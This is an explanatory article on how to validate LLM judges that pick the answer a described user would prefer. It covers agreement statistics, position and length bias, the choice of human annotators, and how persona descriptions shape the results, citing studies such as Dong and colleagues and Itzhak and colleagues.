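# Validating LLM judges of persona fit against human annotators

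## How an LLM judges answers for a persona, and what validation tests

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of having a large language model (LLM) assess text that another model wrote. Developers most often use it to compare chatbots. They send the same request to two chatbots and ask a third model, the judge, which answer is better. They then combine the verdicts from many requests into a win rate or a ranking.

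*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM judges. It distinguished pairwise comparison, where the judge picks answer A, answer B or a tie, from grading, where it scores a single answer. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) adds listwise judging, where the judge evaluates several answers at once. Pairwise comparison can reveal small differences that are missed when answers are scored separately, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems.

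LLM judges are appealing because of their low cost. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes pairwise judging as a default evaluation tool, orders of magnitude cheaper than human annotators. Early evidence also suggested that it works. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. But GPT-4 was judging which answer was better in general, not which was better for a particular person.

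### Judging for a described user

A persona is a written description of a user, and a persona-conditioned judge is an LLM asked which of two answers better serves that persona. The prompt in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) is typical. It contains a user profile, a question, two answers, and an instruction to select the answer "that the user would most likely prefer".

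A general judge can rely on qualities that nearly every reader values, such as accuracy, but a persona-conditioned judge has to infer what a particular person wants from a few lines that may not be relevant. Dong and colleagues call this problem persona sparsity. In their example, you can't tell much about what someone likes to drink from knowing that they are a doctor.

Dong and colleagues tested how much a persona description helps by having LLM judges predict choices that real people had already made, where guessing would score 50%. Adding the persona raised accuracy from 68.5% to 72.8% on PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations with feedback from participants in 75 countries, and from 57.5% to 63.5% on OpinionQA, which holds Americans' answers to survey questions. Most of the judge's success on PRISM therefore didn't depend on who was asking, because one answer was often plainly better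 for any user. For this reason, it helps to also run a no-persona judge, which is the same model shown the same pair without the description.

Giving an LLM judge a persona can also reduce its agreement with humans. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) tested personas on LLMs that judge the relevance of search results. The personas did not consistently improve agreement with human judgements, and on one set of more interpretive queries they moved GPT-4o's judgements further from the human labels.

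### One verdict, step by step

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe-testing", the informal way people try out models on their own tasks. For the study, they built a judging pipeline for coding questions, with all the usual parts.

Each item given to the LLM judge contains one persona, one prompt and two responses. One persona, the Beginner Student, is an undergraduate with limited Python experience who wants clear, well-explained code. Another, the Advanced Developer, prefers efficient solutions and little guidance. A typical prompt asks for a Python function that checks whether two numbers differ at exactly one bit position.

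The judge then compares the responses from the persona's point of view on seven quality dimensions, including clarity, workflow fit (whether this user could use the answer with little friction) and anthropomorphism (whether it feels like talking to a human or a robot). For each dimension, the judge outputs A wins, B wins or tie, with a confidence score and a rationale.

The judge then compares the two responses again in the opposite order, because LLM judges can have position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, or second. Zheng and colleagues tested this with pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same result in both orders 65.0% of the time and Claude-v1 only 23.8%, and the judges mostly favoured the first answer. Newer models still have this bias, sometimes favouring the second answer instead. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared judges on text summaries and counted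 how often each judge chose the same position after the swap. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position both times in 794 cases and the first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 68 cases for the second position and 38 for the first. Position bias affects results less when the answers come from clearly different systems. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) ran five judges over 4,000 chatbot comparisons and found them consistent across the two orders in 78.5% to 89.4% of cases.

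Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and call everything else a tie. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the same rule. When the two orders give different winners, Itzhak and colleagues instead use the judge's confidence scores to choose between them. They also reran their analysis with the tie rule, and most win rates barely changed. The exception was their closest match-up, between the models Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B. For one persona, an AI researcher, ties on the original benchmark prompts rose from 4% to 20%, and the larger model's win rate fell from 53% to 42%. The choice of rule is therefore worth reporting when two models are nearly level.

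Finally, the pipeline determines the overall preference. It starts by running the benchmark's own tests on the code. If only one response passes, that response wins, regardless of the judge's verdict on tone. Otherwise, the pipeline combines the dimension verdicts, weighting each from 1 to 5 by how much the persona cares about that dimension.

This three-dimension example uses the weights Itzhak and colleagues gave their two personas, but the responses and verdicts are invented. Response A is a bare function with one line on its running time. Response B explains the same function step by step in a friendly tone. Both pass the tests.

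| Quality dimension | Verdict | Beginner's weight | Advanced Developer's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | B wins | 5 | 3 |
| Workflow fit | A wins | 2 | 5 |
| Anthropomorphism | B wins | 5 | 1 |
| Total for A | | 2 | 5 |
| Total for B | | 10 | 4 |

B wins for the beginner, 10 to 2, and A wins for the developer, 5 to 4. With equal weights, B would have won for both, two dimensions to one.

The example holds the verdicts fixed so that only the weights differ. In the real pipeline, the judge assesses each dimension from the persona's point of view, so the verdicts can also differ between personas. On the original prompts, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o in 9% of comparisons for the beginner and 88% for the developer. When Itzhak and colleagues set all the weights equal, the figures were 9% and 87%. Almost the whole gap between the two personas therefore came from how the judge assessed the dimensions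 for each one, which is what a validation study has to check.

Human annotators do not usually add up weights. Itzhak and colleagues asked theirs to state an overall preference directly, and told them that correctness was not the criterion. Anyone comparing an LLM judge with human annotators therefore needs to say whether the judge stated its overall preference directly or a formula produced it.

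### Measuring agreement

A judge's verdicts alone can't show whether it is judging fit to the persona. If it keeps choosing the longer answer for a beginner, it may be picking the one that explains more, as beginners want, or it may just favour long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* shows formally that comparison data alone cannot separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for how it is presented. In its tests of fifteen judges, cheap models had a strong bias towards length and frontier models had none, so each judge has to be checked separately, most obviously against a set of labels from people.

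The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, written Po for "observed": the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that raters agree fairly often by luck. If two people each answer "A" nine times out of ten without reading anything, they will match on 82% of items. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

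Take 20 items with a label from one annotator and one from the judge. These numbers are invented too.

| | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator: A | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Annotator: B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Annotator: tie | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |

The matching labels lie on the diagonal: 8 + 4 + 3 = 15, so Po = 15/20 = 0.75. For Pe, multiply the two raters' shares for each label and add the results. Both chose A half the time, which gives 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. For B it is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, and for ties 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. That makes Pe = 0.375, and

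κ = (0.75 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.60

The judge and the annotator covered 60% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

The correction can be large. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, compares LLM judges with one another on pass-or-fail items. They agreed on 94–96% of them, which sounds close to perfect. But about 90% of the items pass under any judge, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 85%, and κ was only 0.53 to 0.64. (κ has troubles of its own when labels are this lopsided, or when there are many ties.)

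### Three claims that agreement might support

A reported κ of 0.60 between a persona-conditioned judge and some people could be taken to show at least three things: that the judge applies the persona description as other readers do, that it predicts what real users of that kind prefer, or that it ranks models correctly for those users. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the other two.

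Agreement with other readers is the easiest to test. Researchers give annotators the same persona, prompt and responses as the judge, then compare labels. In the human study by Itzhak and colleagues, six graduate students judged on behalf of the beginner and the developer. On the original benchmark prompts, they agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time, with a κ of 0.78. This is decent evidence, though from a small sample, that students and models draw similar conclusions from the same short persona descriptions. It doesn't show whether those conclusions are true. Both might favor a chatty walkthrough for the beginner, for example, when actual beginners find it tiresome.

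To find that out, someone has to ask the users. Dong and colleagues used OpinionQA, where respondents had given their own answers. For 300 of those answers, GPT-4 and a group of crowd annotators read the respondent's profile and guessed which of two options the person had chosen. GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time, and the majority vote of three annotators was right 63.3% of the time. A judge that copied the annotators' majority verdict on every item would agree with them perfectly and still get about 110 of the 300 answers wrong. The error rate may be different for chatbot answers than for these survey questions, but there too, agreement with annotators would not show that a judge is right about the users.

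Adding more judges does not fix this. Han and Kim cite an analysis by Arena, which runs a website where users put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Even when twelve LLM judges all chose the same response, the user who had made the request agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement will be due to careless voting, but the unanimous judges were still a poor guide to the user's choice. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) instead drops the written persona, shows the model earlier verdicts by the same evaluator, and asks it to predict the next one. A good result would support a claim about that evaluator, but it would not show that a model can predict verdicts as well from a short description.

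A judge's agreement with people on single items doesn't determine how well it ranks models, because errors can cancel out over many comparisons or pile up in one direction. Han and Kim compared five judges with Arena users' votes on nine systems. Agreement on single items was low for every judge, with κ between 0.05 and 0.30, but the quality of their rankings varied widely. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a κ of 0.27 and a τ of 0.89. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a κ of 0.22 and a τ of 0.67, which means it put four more of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order. Some of the errors were systematic. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh, while two judges also made by Anthropic ranked it fourth.

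Those votes came from the general public, without personas, and a ranking that is correct for the public could be wrong for a particular kind of user. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) computed separate rankings for 115 active Arena users and compared each with the ranking from everyone's votes. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which update after every vote, and 0.04 with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from all of a user's votes together. They conclude that the overall ranking fails most individuals, which is probably too strong. Some of these users had cast only 25 votes, and 20 models make 190 possible pairs, so much of the disagreement between individual and overall rankings must be noise. The large difference between two standard methods applied to the same votes is another reason for doubt. Different models surely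 suit different people, but measuring how much preferences differ, for beginners or anyone else, would take far more votes per group than most of these users cast.

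## Whose judgement serves as the human standard

To validate a judge on the Beginner Student persona, researchers need people to say which of two coding answers suits that student better. They could ask real beginners, have people who resemble the student (perhaps in age or background) guess, or give the persona to anyone willing to read it. A κ of 0.60 means something different depending on which group supplied the labels.

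Dong and colleagues call an evaluation first-person when it comes from the person the answer should suit, and third-person when it comes from outsiders working from a description of that person. The distinction depends on what annotators are asked as well as who they are. A beginner who says which answer they prefer gives a first-person judgement, but the same beginner guessing what another student would prefer gives a third-person one, however alike the two students are.

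Some personas describe a real individual, such as a survey respondent, but the Beginner Student describes a type, so no single person can settle what the student wants. The closest substitute is to ask a group of people who fit the description what they want themselves, and they won't always agree.

### Asking the users

A judge's agreement with users is direct evidence that it predicts their preferences. Most claims about personalization need this evidence, but few researchers collect it. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) surveyed 31 personalization papers from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Seventeen of the papers used LLM judges, and two ran studies with real end users.

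Balepur and colleagues built a tool that infers a researcher's profile from papers the researcher picks, proposes ways to tailor a report to that profile, and then writes the report. An LLM judge given the profiles of simulated researchers chose the tailored proposals over generic ones more than 90% of the time. Five real researchers who tried an early version liked roughly 60% of each kind. That is a very small sample, and liking proposals one at a time isn't the same as choosing between two lists. Still, a judge that sees a profile will naturally choose proposals written to match it, whether or not the researcher wants them.

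Another 21 researchers then used an improved version on their own questions and liked 73% of what it produced. Balepur and colleagues tested whether four LLM judges could predict which outputs the researchers would dislike, giving each judge the context the researchers had seen and six worked examples. The test set held two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always answering "liked" would have scored about 67%. None of the four judges did significantly better than that. The test was hard because one of the two liked outputs was always the one closest in style to the disliked output.

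Results for survey answers are similar. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a recent counterpart to the OpinionQA test, compared models with a simple lookup by demographic group. On the General Social Survey, which covers Americans, no model beat the lookup, which was right 58.9% of the time. On the World Values Survey, every model scored 13.9 to 21.8 points below the lookup. The lookup draws on real answers from similar people, so even crude first-person data can be more useful than a model's guess about a described person.

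A judge might do better if it knew an annotator's past verdicts. *PERSONAJUDGE* tested this with 32 trained annotators, who compared chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness and could answer A, B or neutral. With no information about the annotator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 48.2% of the harmlessness verdicts and 50.0% of the helpfulness verdicts. When it was given eight of the annotator's earlier verdicts and spoken reasons, it matched 58.1% for harmlessness and 55.8% for helpfulness.

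Those are real gains, but simulation didn't reliably beat a rule that always predicts the annotator's own most frequent label. The hardest cases were those where an annotator disagreed with the majority. Across all the settings tested, the simulated verdict was right in 36–37% of these cases, compared with 33% for picking one of the three labels at random. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. This evidence suggests that LLMs mostly capture what people have in common, so a validation study against individual users is likely to find low agreement where their tastes are unusual.

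First-person labels have faults too. People change their minds, so even an ideal judge would miss some verdicts that a user would reverse a week later. The annotators in *PERSONAJUDGE* were not asked to repeat any items, so nobody knows how much of the remaining error was avoidable. Users also know what they like better than they know what will help them. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, the researchers had to guess how useful a report would turn out to be, and some assumed that content was missing when the tool had only failed to highlight it. A beginner could choose the friendlier of two explanations without noticing that it is wrong.

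The fees can be low. Balepur and colleagues paid $30–40 an hour for 90-minute sessions, or about $1,000 in total for 21 people and 1,044 judgements. The researchers' time is a larger burden, because they had to find suitable people and sat in on every interview.

### Recruiting people who resemble the users

When researchers can't reach the users, people who resemble them might guess better than people who don't. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests this most directly. The researchers collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States and asked them which emotions each of their posts expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six annotators then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five LLMs also labelled the posts.

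Li and colleagues scored the labels with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of an annotator's chosen emotions that were also the author's) with recall (the share of the author's emotions that the annotator found). Matched annotators scored 0.32, unmatched annotators 0.28 and the LLMs 0.40. The LLMs and the matched annotators had the same precision, 0.38, so the LLMs' lead came entirely from higher recall, 0.50 against 0.29. Telling the LLMs the author's age, gender and race improved their scores by a statistically detectable but practically negligible amount.

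These scores don't directly measure how well outsiders can predict which response a user would prefer. Choosing several emotions from a long list is much harder than choosing between two answers. The annotators also had to infer what an author felt from a short post, sometimes without the conversation around it. For example, one author introduced a pet dove with a smiley and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. In a preference study, the annotator can read everything the user would read, and one answer is often clearly better for any user. Outsiders should do better at predicting preferences than at naming emotions.

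The finding about matching probably carries over, at least in direction. In both tasks the annotator guesses at something private, and a shared background supplies some of the missing context. But sharing age, gender and race gained only 0.04, and there is little reason to expect more from those traits when annotators compare Python answers. For the Beginner Student, it would be more sensible to match annotators on programming experience.

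Annotators who closely match a persona may also be more useful if they give their own preferences instead of guessing the persona's. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately by giving their own. Similarly, a beginner who annotates for the Beginner Student provides first-person evidence about one member of the group by stating their own preference, but may override a good answer with a stereotype of beginners if asked to imagine the student.

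Matching can also fail during recruitment. Li and colleagues wanted about ten authors for each combination of age, gender and race, but their crowdsourcing platform had too few Asian participants aged 44–59. They had also hoped to include Hispanic and non-binary people but could not find enough of either. The fees were small, at $2.50 per author and $2.00 per annotator for a session of about ten minutes, so raising them wouldn't have cost much, but the missing participants were mostly not on the platform.

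### Experts

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) used domain experts as the human standard. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of answers to 25 questions in their field. A GPT-4 judge agreed with the dietitians' overall preferences 64% of the time and with the psychologists' 60% of the time. Dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and psychologists 72%.

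Szymanski and colleagues then told the judge to act as an expert, and agreement rose by four percentage points in each field. They also paid ordinary users $12 an hour to compare the same answers, and these users agreed more with the judge when it hadn't been given this instruction. A judge can therefore look better or worse depending on who checks it, which is a good reason to choose the annotators before seeing any results.

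Experts are the right people to say whether advice about diabetes is safe, and several spotted harmful statements that the judge's explanations did not mention. They are also the right people if the persona is a dietitian. But if the persona is a patient, a dietitian is still a third-person annotator, with better medical knowledge but no direct access to what the patient prefers. For example, GPT-4 tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted short, plain answers that wouldn't overwhelm a client. The experts have met many clients and are probably right about them, but no clients took part in the study.

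Newer judges come closer to experts. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compares LLM judges with the majority vote of human annotators on suggestions for improving user interfaces. GPT-5.4 reached a κ of 0.48 and GPT-5.5 reached 0.591, while the average between pairs of experts was 0.724. The paper treats 0.724 as the ceiling and credits GPT-5.5 with 82% of human agreement. This slightly overstates the judge's performance, because a majority vote is steadier than any one expert, so a good judge should be able to agree with it more often than two experts agree with each other.

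### Giving the persona to outside readers

Most validation studies of persona-conditioned judges use annotators who know the user only from a description. Itzhak and colleagues used graduate students, as did *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), where the judge matched the annotators' majority 90% of the time. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators rated responses against a user's attributes one by one. Such annotators are easy to find and cheap to hire, and agreement with them shows that the judge interprets the description much as they do.

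In the OpinionQA experiment by Dong and colleagues, GPT-4 and annotators from the crowdsourcing site Prolific tried to predict a real person's answers and rated how certain they were of each guess. The table splits the 300 cases by these certainty ratings.

| | All cases | High certainty | Lower certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three annotators | 190 of 300 (63.3%) | 30 of 42 (71.4%) | 160 of 258 (62.0%) |
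| GPT-4 | 187 of 300 (62.3%) | 38 of 48 (79.2%) | 149 of 252 (59.1%) |

Dong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 performs about as well as the annotators overall and surpasses them when certain. The table supports the first conclusion much better than the second. The high-certainty groups are small, and the annotators would have been ahead if GPT-4 had missed four more of its 48 high-certainty cases. The groups also contain different cases, because GPT-4 and the annotators were certain about different people.

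Any two annotators gave the same answer 59.7% of the time on average. Dong and colleagues call this reasonably high, but coin-flipping would produce 50%. Individual annotators were less accurate than the majority vote, which was right 63.3% of the time, and with only two options, one annotator must be right whenever two disagree. It follows that when two annotators agreed, both were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

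Psychologists have found similar limits in how well people read one another. Eyal and colleagues ran 25 experiments on this, several of them about preferences. In one, people predicted someone else's responses to 21 opinion statements, such as whether they would like to spend a year in London or Paris. Romantic partners' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true answers, and strangers' predictions 0.07. Strangers did better when predicting preferences for films aimed at men or at women, with a correlation of 0.40, presumably because knowing someone's sex helps there. A persona tells annotators more than they would know about a stranger, but persona sparsity limits how much that helps.

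Eyal and colleagues mainly tested whether it helps to imagine another person's perspective, which is more or less what annotation instructions ask for. Across the nine experiments in which people predicted a partner's or a stranger's views, the instruction to do this did not improve any measure of accuracy and slightly reduced one, although most people surveyed expected it to help. Talking to the other person did help. *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021) also reports that people usually project their own views onto others, and that this works less well than asking. In a validation study, better instructions are therefore unlikely to make up for a persona with little detail. Adding information from real users is more likely to.

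Outsiders can read a user's whole conversation and still rate it differently from the user. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, had people chat with a dialogue system and rate how much they liked the conversation. Three outsiders then read each of 96 conversations and rated it as if they had been the user. The correlation between the users' ratings and the outsiders' average was 0.14 for conversations about emotional experiences and 0.35 for conversations about factual topics. The outsiders also agreed poorly with one another, so part of their disagreement with the users must come from noise in their own ratings.

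Numaya and colleagues also had GPT-4o score how closely the system's style matched the user's. In the factual conversations, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the outsiders' liking and 0.27 with the users'. This weakly supports the worry that LLM judges resemble onlookers more than users. For ratings of style itself, the emotional conversations showed the opposite pattern, and all the correlations there were small.

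Long texts make third-person annotation worse. Itzhak and colleagues' annotators called the work "exhaustive", and some admitted to skimming long responses and relying on rules of thumb. If tired readers and an LLM judge both prefer the longer or better-formatted answer, they will agree for reasons unrelated to the persona.

### Is it enough to match third-person annotators?

There is a practical argument for using crowd annotators as the human standard. Researchers already accept them as a way to evaluate personalized systems, and an LLM judge that gives the same verdicts can replace them at a fraction of the price. Dong and colleagues found GPT-4 about as accurate as a crowd majority, and Li and colleagues found LLMs more accurate than either group of human annotators in their study.

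This is a reasonable case for replacing those annotators, but it doesn't show that the judge or the annotators are right about the users. Suppose a judge agrees with the annotators' majority on 90% of two-way choices, and the majority is right about 63% of users. The judge could be right on all or none of the remaining 10%, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 53% to 73%. Measuring agreement can also penalize a better judge, since every case where the judge is right and the annotators are wrong lowers its agreement score.

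The main danger is that LLM judges and human annotators share a stereotype of the user. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators from Prolific guessed which of two dialogue systems a user would find more satisfying. Excluding ties, two LLM judges agreed with the annotators 76.3% of the time on average, while the annotators agreed with one another only 65.1% of the time. This difference does not by itself show that the judges understood the users better than the annotators did.

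A simpler possible explanation is that the judges were more consistent than the annotators in giving the answer most people would give. Suppose every pair has an obvious answer, which the judge always gives and each annotator gives 76.3% of the time, otherwise slipping. Two annotators would then agree on 64% of pairs (0.763² + 0.237²), very close to what the study found. Neither percentage shows whether the users would have given that answer too.

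*WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of how a stereotype can get into both the human and the model labels. Nine annotators chose the response a famous person would prefer. Their agreement with GPT-4's choices averaged 78%, ranging from 70% for Joe Biden and Ellen DeGeneres to 95% for Donald Trump. The annotators first took a two-question quiz about their celebrity, and anyone who failed had to read at least the person's Wikipedia page. They were told to prefer responses in line with the person's known views and not to overthink it.

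One quiz question had "vegan" as the correct description of DeGeneres's diet, at least at some point in her life, though Tang and colleagues note that she is no longer vegan. If an annotator and the judge both picked the vegan recipe, that would count as a success, even though DeGeneres might well want the other one. None of the celebrities took part, so the 78% shows that GPT-4 and the annotators had similar ideas of these people's public images. The figure is also rough, since it is based on two annotators and ten questions per celebrity.

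Some studies don't need to establish what real users prefer. A company might write a persona as a specification, for example a beginner who wants plain words, short steps and no jargon, and check whether the judge follows it. The right standard is then the judgement of people who can read the specification competently. Real beginners could be misleading annotators, because one who happens to like terse code would disagree with a judge that had applied the specification correctly.

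This reply is sound, as long as the conclusion stays equally narrow and doesn't turn into a finding about which model beginners prefer. The annotators and the judge must also work from the same information. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) does this in a related task, in which a human annotator and the judge, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled claims that models had made about a user. Both saw the same revealed facts, request and claim. The quiz in *WikiPersonas* instead encouraged annotators to use whatever they knew.

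Even when annotators and the LLM judge see the same inputs, a short persona leaves gaps that they fill with assumptions. Researchers could ask annotators to mark the line of the persona that supports each verdict, or to say that no line does. Agreement on the supported verdicts would be good evidence that the judge applies the description. Agreement on the rest would mostly show that people and LLMs make similar assumptions about the kind of person described.

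### Recruiting and screening for each claim

If the claim is that a judge applies a written persona as other readers do, the annotators need to be careful readers who can understand the responses. Annotators of coding answers should therefore be tested on whether they can follow the code. A short quiz on the persona is also worthwhile, if every answer is in the persona text. Attention checks, like those Numaya and colleagues used, catch people who aren't reading, and short sessions reduce skimming. Li and colleagues discarded annotators who often contradicted themselves, for example by labelling a post both neutral and angry. Researchers should not remove people for disagreeing with the majority or with the judge, because that inflates the agreement they are trying to measure.

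A claim about what real users prefer should rest on annotators who fit the persona and give their own preferences. People can falsely claim to be beginners to get into a paid study, so a small programming exercise is a better screen than self-report. Balepur and colleagues used a pilot survey to find people who already used research tools like theirs, and had them bring their own papers and questions. If each persona describes an individual participant, that person should supply the details before seeing any responses, so that their reactions don't shape the description. Repeating a few items after a week or two would show how consistent each person is.

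Having a few outside readers label the same items, as in the experiment by Dong and colleagues, also helps explain why a judge fails to predict the users' labels. If the outside readers fail too, the persona probably lacks the information that matters, but if they succeed, the problem is the judge.

To establish how a group of users ranks models, the number of people matters more than the number of labels from each. A hundred beginners judging ten pairs each represent beginners better than ten judging a hundred pairs each, because the results from ten people depend heavily on their individual tastes. The recruits also have to resemble the group in ways that could affect their preferences. For example, beginners from a single university course have had the same teacher and may have learned to like the same style of explanation.

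## Choosing and describing the personas

Agreement between a judge and annotators depends partly on what the persona description includes. If the persona is a student who "wants clear, well-explained code", the judge and the annotators will probably both pick the answer with more explanation. If the description includes only the student's age and religion, both have to guess, so the same judge will agree with the annotators less often.

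### Where personas come from

The simplest approach is to write archetypes, as Itzhak and colleagues did. Besides the Beginner Student and the Advanced Developer, they wrote an Intermediate Learner and an AI Researcher. They fixed the descriptions and weights before running any experiments and didn't tune them afterwards, so they couldn't have reworded a persona until the results looked good. A study with archetypes supports conclusions about those descriptions, but not about how many users fit them or whether those users want what the descriptions say.

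Demographic profiles list facts such as age, education and religion. Dong and colleagues took their profiles from real people whose choices they knew. If those people are a fair sample of a population, the results can generalize to it, at least for judges given the same facts. The drawback is persona sparsity, which means that a profile contains too little information to predict the person's choices reliably.

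A third kind of persona comes from a user's own posts or history. It can contain evidence about the task itself, but it supports conclusions only about people who leave such records, and frequent posters may not be typical. Itzhak and colleagues built a tool that extracts preferences from a person's public material and leaves a field blank when the material doesn't support an entry. They applied it to only two cases, a beginner who posts in a Reddit forum for learning Python and Fireship, a YouTube channel about advanced coding, and checked both profiles by hand.

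They then had LLM judges compare GPT-5.1, which tends to give short answers, with GPT-OSS-20B, which writes more like a tutor. On the original benchmark prompts, GPT-5.1 won 4% of comparisons for the Reddit beginner, close to the 3% for the written Beginner Student. But it won 28% for the YouTube profile, compared with 91% for the written Advanced Developer. Although the test used just 25 coding problems, this 63-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

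Itzhak and colleagues attribute the gap to the YouTube profile's preference for simple, tutorial-style explanations. That is probably right, but the videos show how the presenter explains code to an audience, which may not be how the presenter wants a coding assistant to answer. The written archetype is an expert who prefers brevity, but a real expert may not, so validating a judge on the archetype does not validate it for experts in general.

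Users can also write personas themselves. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, had eight students write 144 personas and then rate responses tailored to those personas, so the raters knew exactly what each persona was supposed to mean. But each student wrote three personas for the same question, so most can't have been self-descriptions, and the ratings are not quite first-person judgements.

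How a persona is built can matter as much as its source. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compared four ways of building personas for simulated users, and none was consistently best. One test checked whether people disclose more to a website that links to its privacy policy. When the personas emphasized security and privacy in general, nearly all of the 100 simulated users gave fake information with or without the link. When the personas were written for the specific scenario, all 100 gave fake information without the link and only 21 did with it, close to the published result for people. A description that emphasizes one attitude too strongly can hide the differences a study is trying to measure.

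### Personas that state their preferences

The Beginner Student's description ends with "I need code that is very clear and well-explained." This sentence gives the judge explicit criteria, so the full description tests whether the judge can follow a short rubric. Without it, the judge would have to infer what an undergraduate with limited Python experience wants, which would test whether it can predict a preference.

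Agreement on the first task can be very high. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), annotators and an LLM judge scored pairs of responses against rubrics written for individual users, and preferred the same response in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. The pairs were also easy to judge, with annotators giving the better responses an average of 0.97 and the worse ones 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The personas in *Whose Boat Does it Float?* come even closer to containing the answer. An LLM saw two responses and wrote a persona to explain why someone might choose a particular one, always in the form "The user is..." followed by "and prefers...". GPT-4o then judged which response that user would choose, and agreed with three PhD students 90% of the time. Balepur and colleagues told the LLM not to copy phrases from the responses, but a persona written to explain a choice will still indicate what that choice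 was. When they tested personalized models, they recognized this problem and added a version of the test that took each persona from a similar prompt instead.

When a persona description states what a beginner wants, agreement between the judge and the annotators shows that the judge can apply a written preference. It doesn't show that the judge can predict what beginners want, because the researchers supplied the preference. Researchers can measure how much the stated preference contributes by preparing two versions of each persona, one with the preference and one with only the background, and having separate groups of annotators label the same pairs under each version. If agreement falls sharply without the stated preference, the judge and the annotators were mostly following it.

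### When the persona says too little

Removing stated preferences leads to the opposite problem, persona sparsity. Dong and colleagues measured it on four datasets. The judges always chose between two options, so guessing would score 50%. They also rated their certainty from 1 to 100, and ratings above 80 counted as high certainty. The table gives the results for GPT-4.

| Dataset | What the judge predicts | Accuracy with persona | Accuracy without persona | High-certainty items | Accuracy on those |
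|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Which response the user wrote | 94.6% | not tested | 243 of 523 | 94% |
| PRISM | Which chatbot answer the user preferred | 72.8% | 68.5% | 120 of 991 | 90% |
| OpinionQA | Which survey answer the user gave | 63.5% | 57.5% | 480 of 3,015 | 80% |
| Empathetic Conversation | Which essay about a news story the user wrote | 59.1% | 49.8% | 4 of 506 | 4 of 4 |

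The 94.6% on Personal Reddit is weaker evidence for personalized judging than it looks, because one of the two responses usually restates something in the profile. Dong and colleagues give the example of a persona who enjoys outdoor activities, with a choice between "I love hiking" and a preference for watching films indoors. They say this is closer to checking whether one text follows from another. In the hardest dataset, the news stories were chosen to provoke sympathy and most people reacted in similar ways, so age, income and personality scores were of little help to the judge.

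Accuracy alone doesn't show how much a persona helps. It was lowest on Empathetic Conversation, yet the persona added about nine percentage points there, compared with four on PRISM, where the better answer was often obvious anyway. (The paper credits the no-persona comparison to another model, Command R+, but its with-persona figures match those for GPT-4. If the two columns come from different models, the gains are less certain.)

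Dong and colleagues also removed parts of the persona. On OpinionQA, they cut it to three features they considered important (education, location and ethnicity), and then to religion alone. As the persona shrank, the number of high-certainty answers GPT-4 gave fell from 480 to 239 and then to 10. Overall accuracy, calculated from their counts, fell much less, from 63.4% to 61.2% and then 58.8%, which is barely above the score with no persona. The full profile, which included political party and ideology, raised accuracy by less than five points over religion alone.

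On PRISM, removing features from the profile made almost no difference. GPT-4 was right 72.7% of the time both with the full profile and with religion alone. With religion alone, it still gave 92 high-certainty answers, and 88% of them were right. In those cases one of the two answers was probably plainly better, since religion alone can't have given GPT-4 much information about the user.

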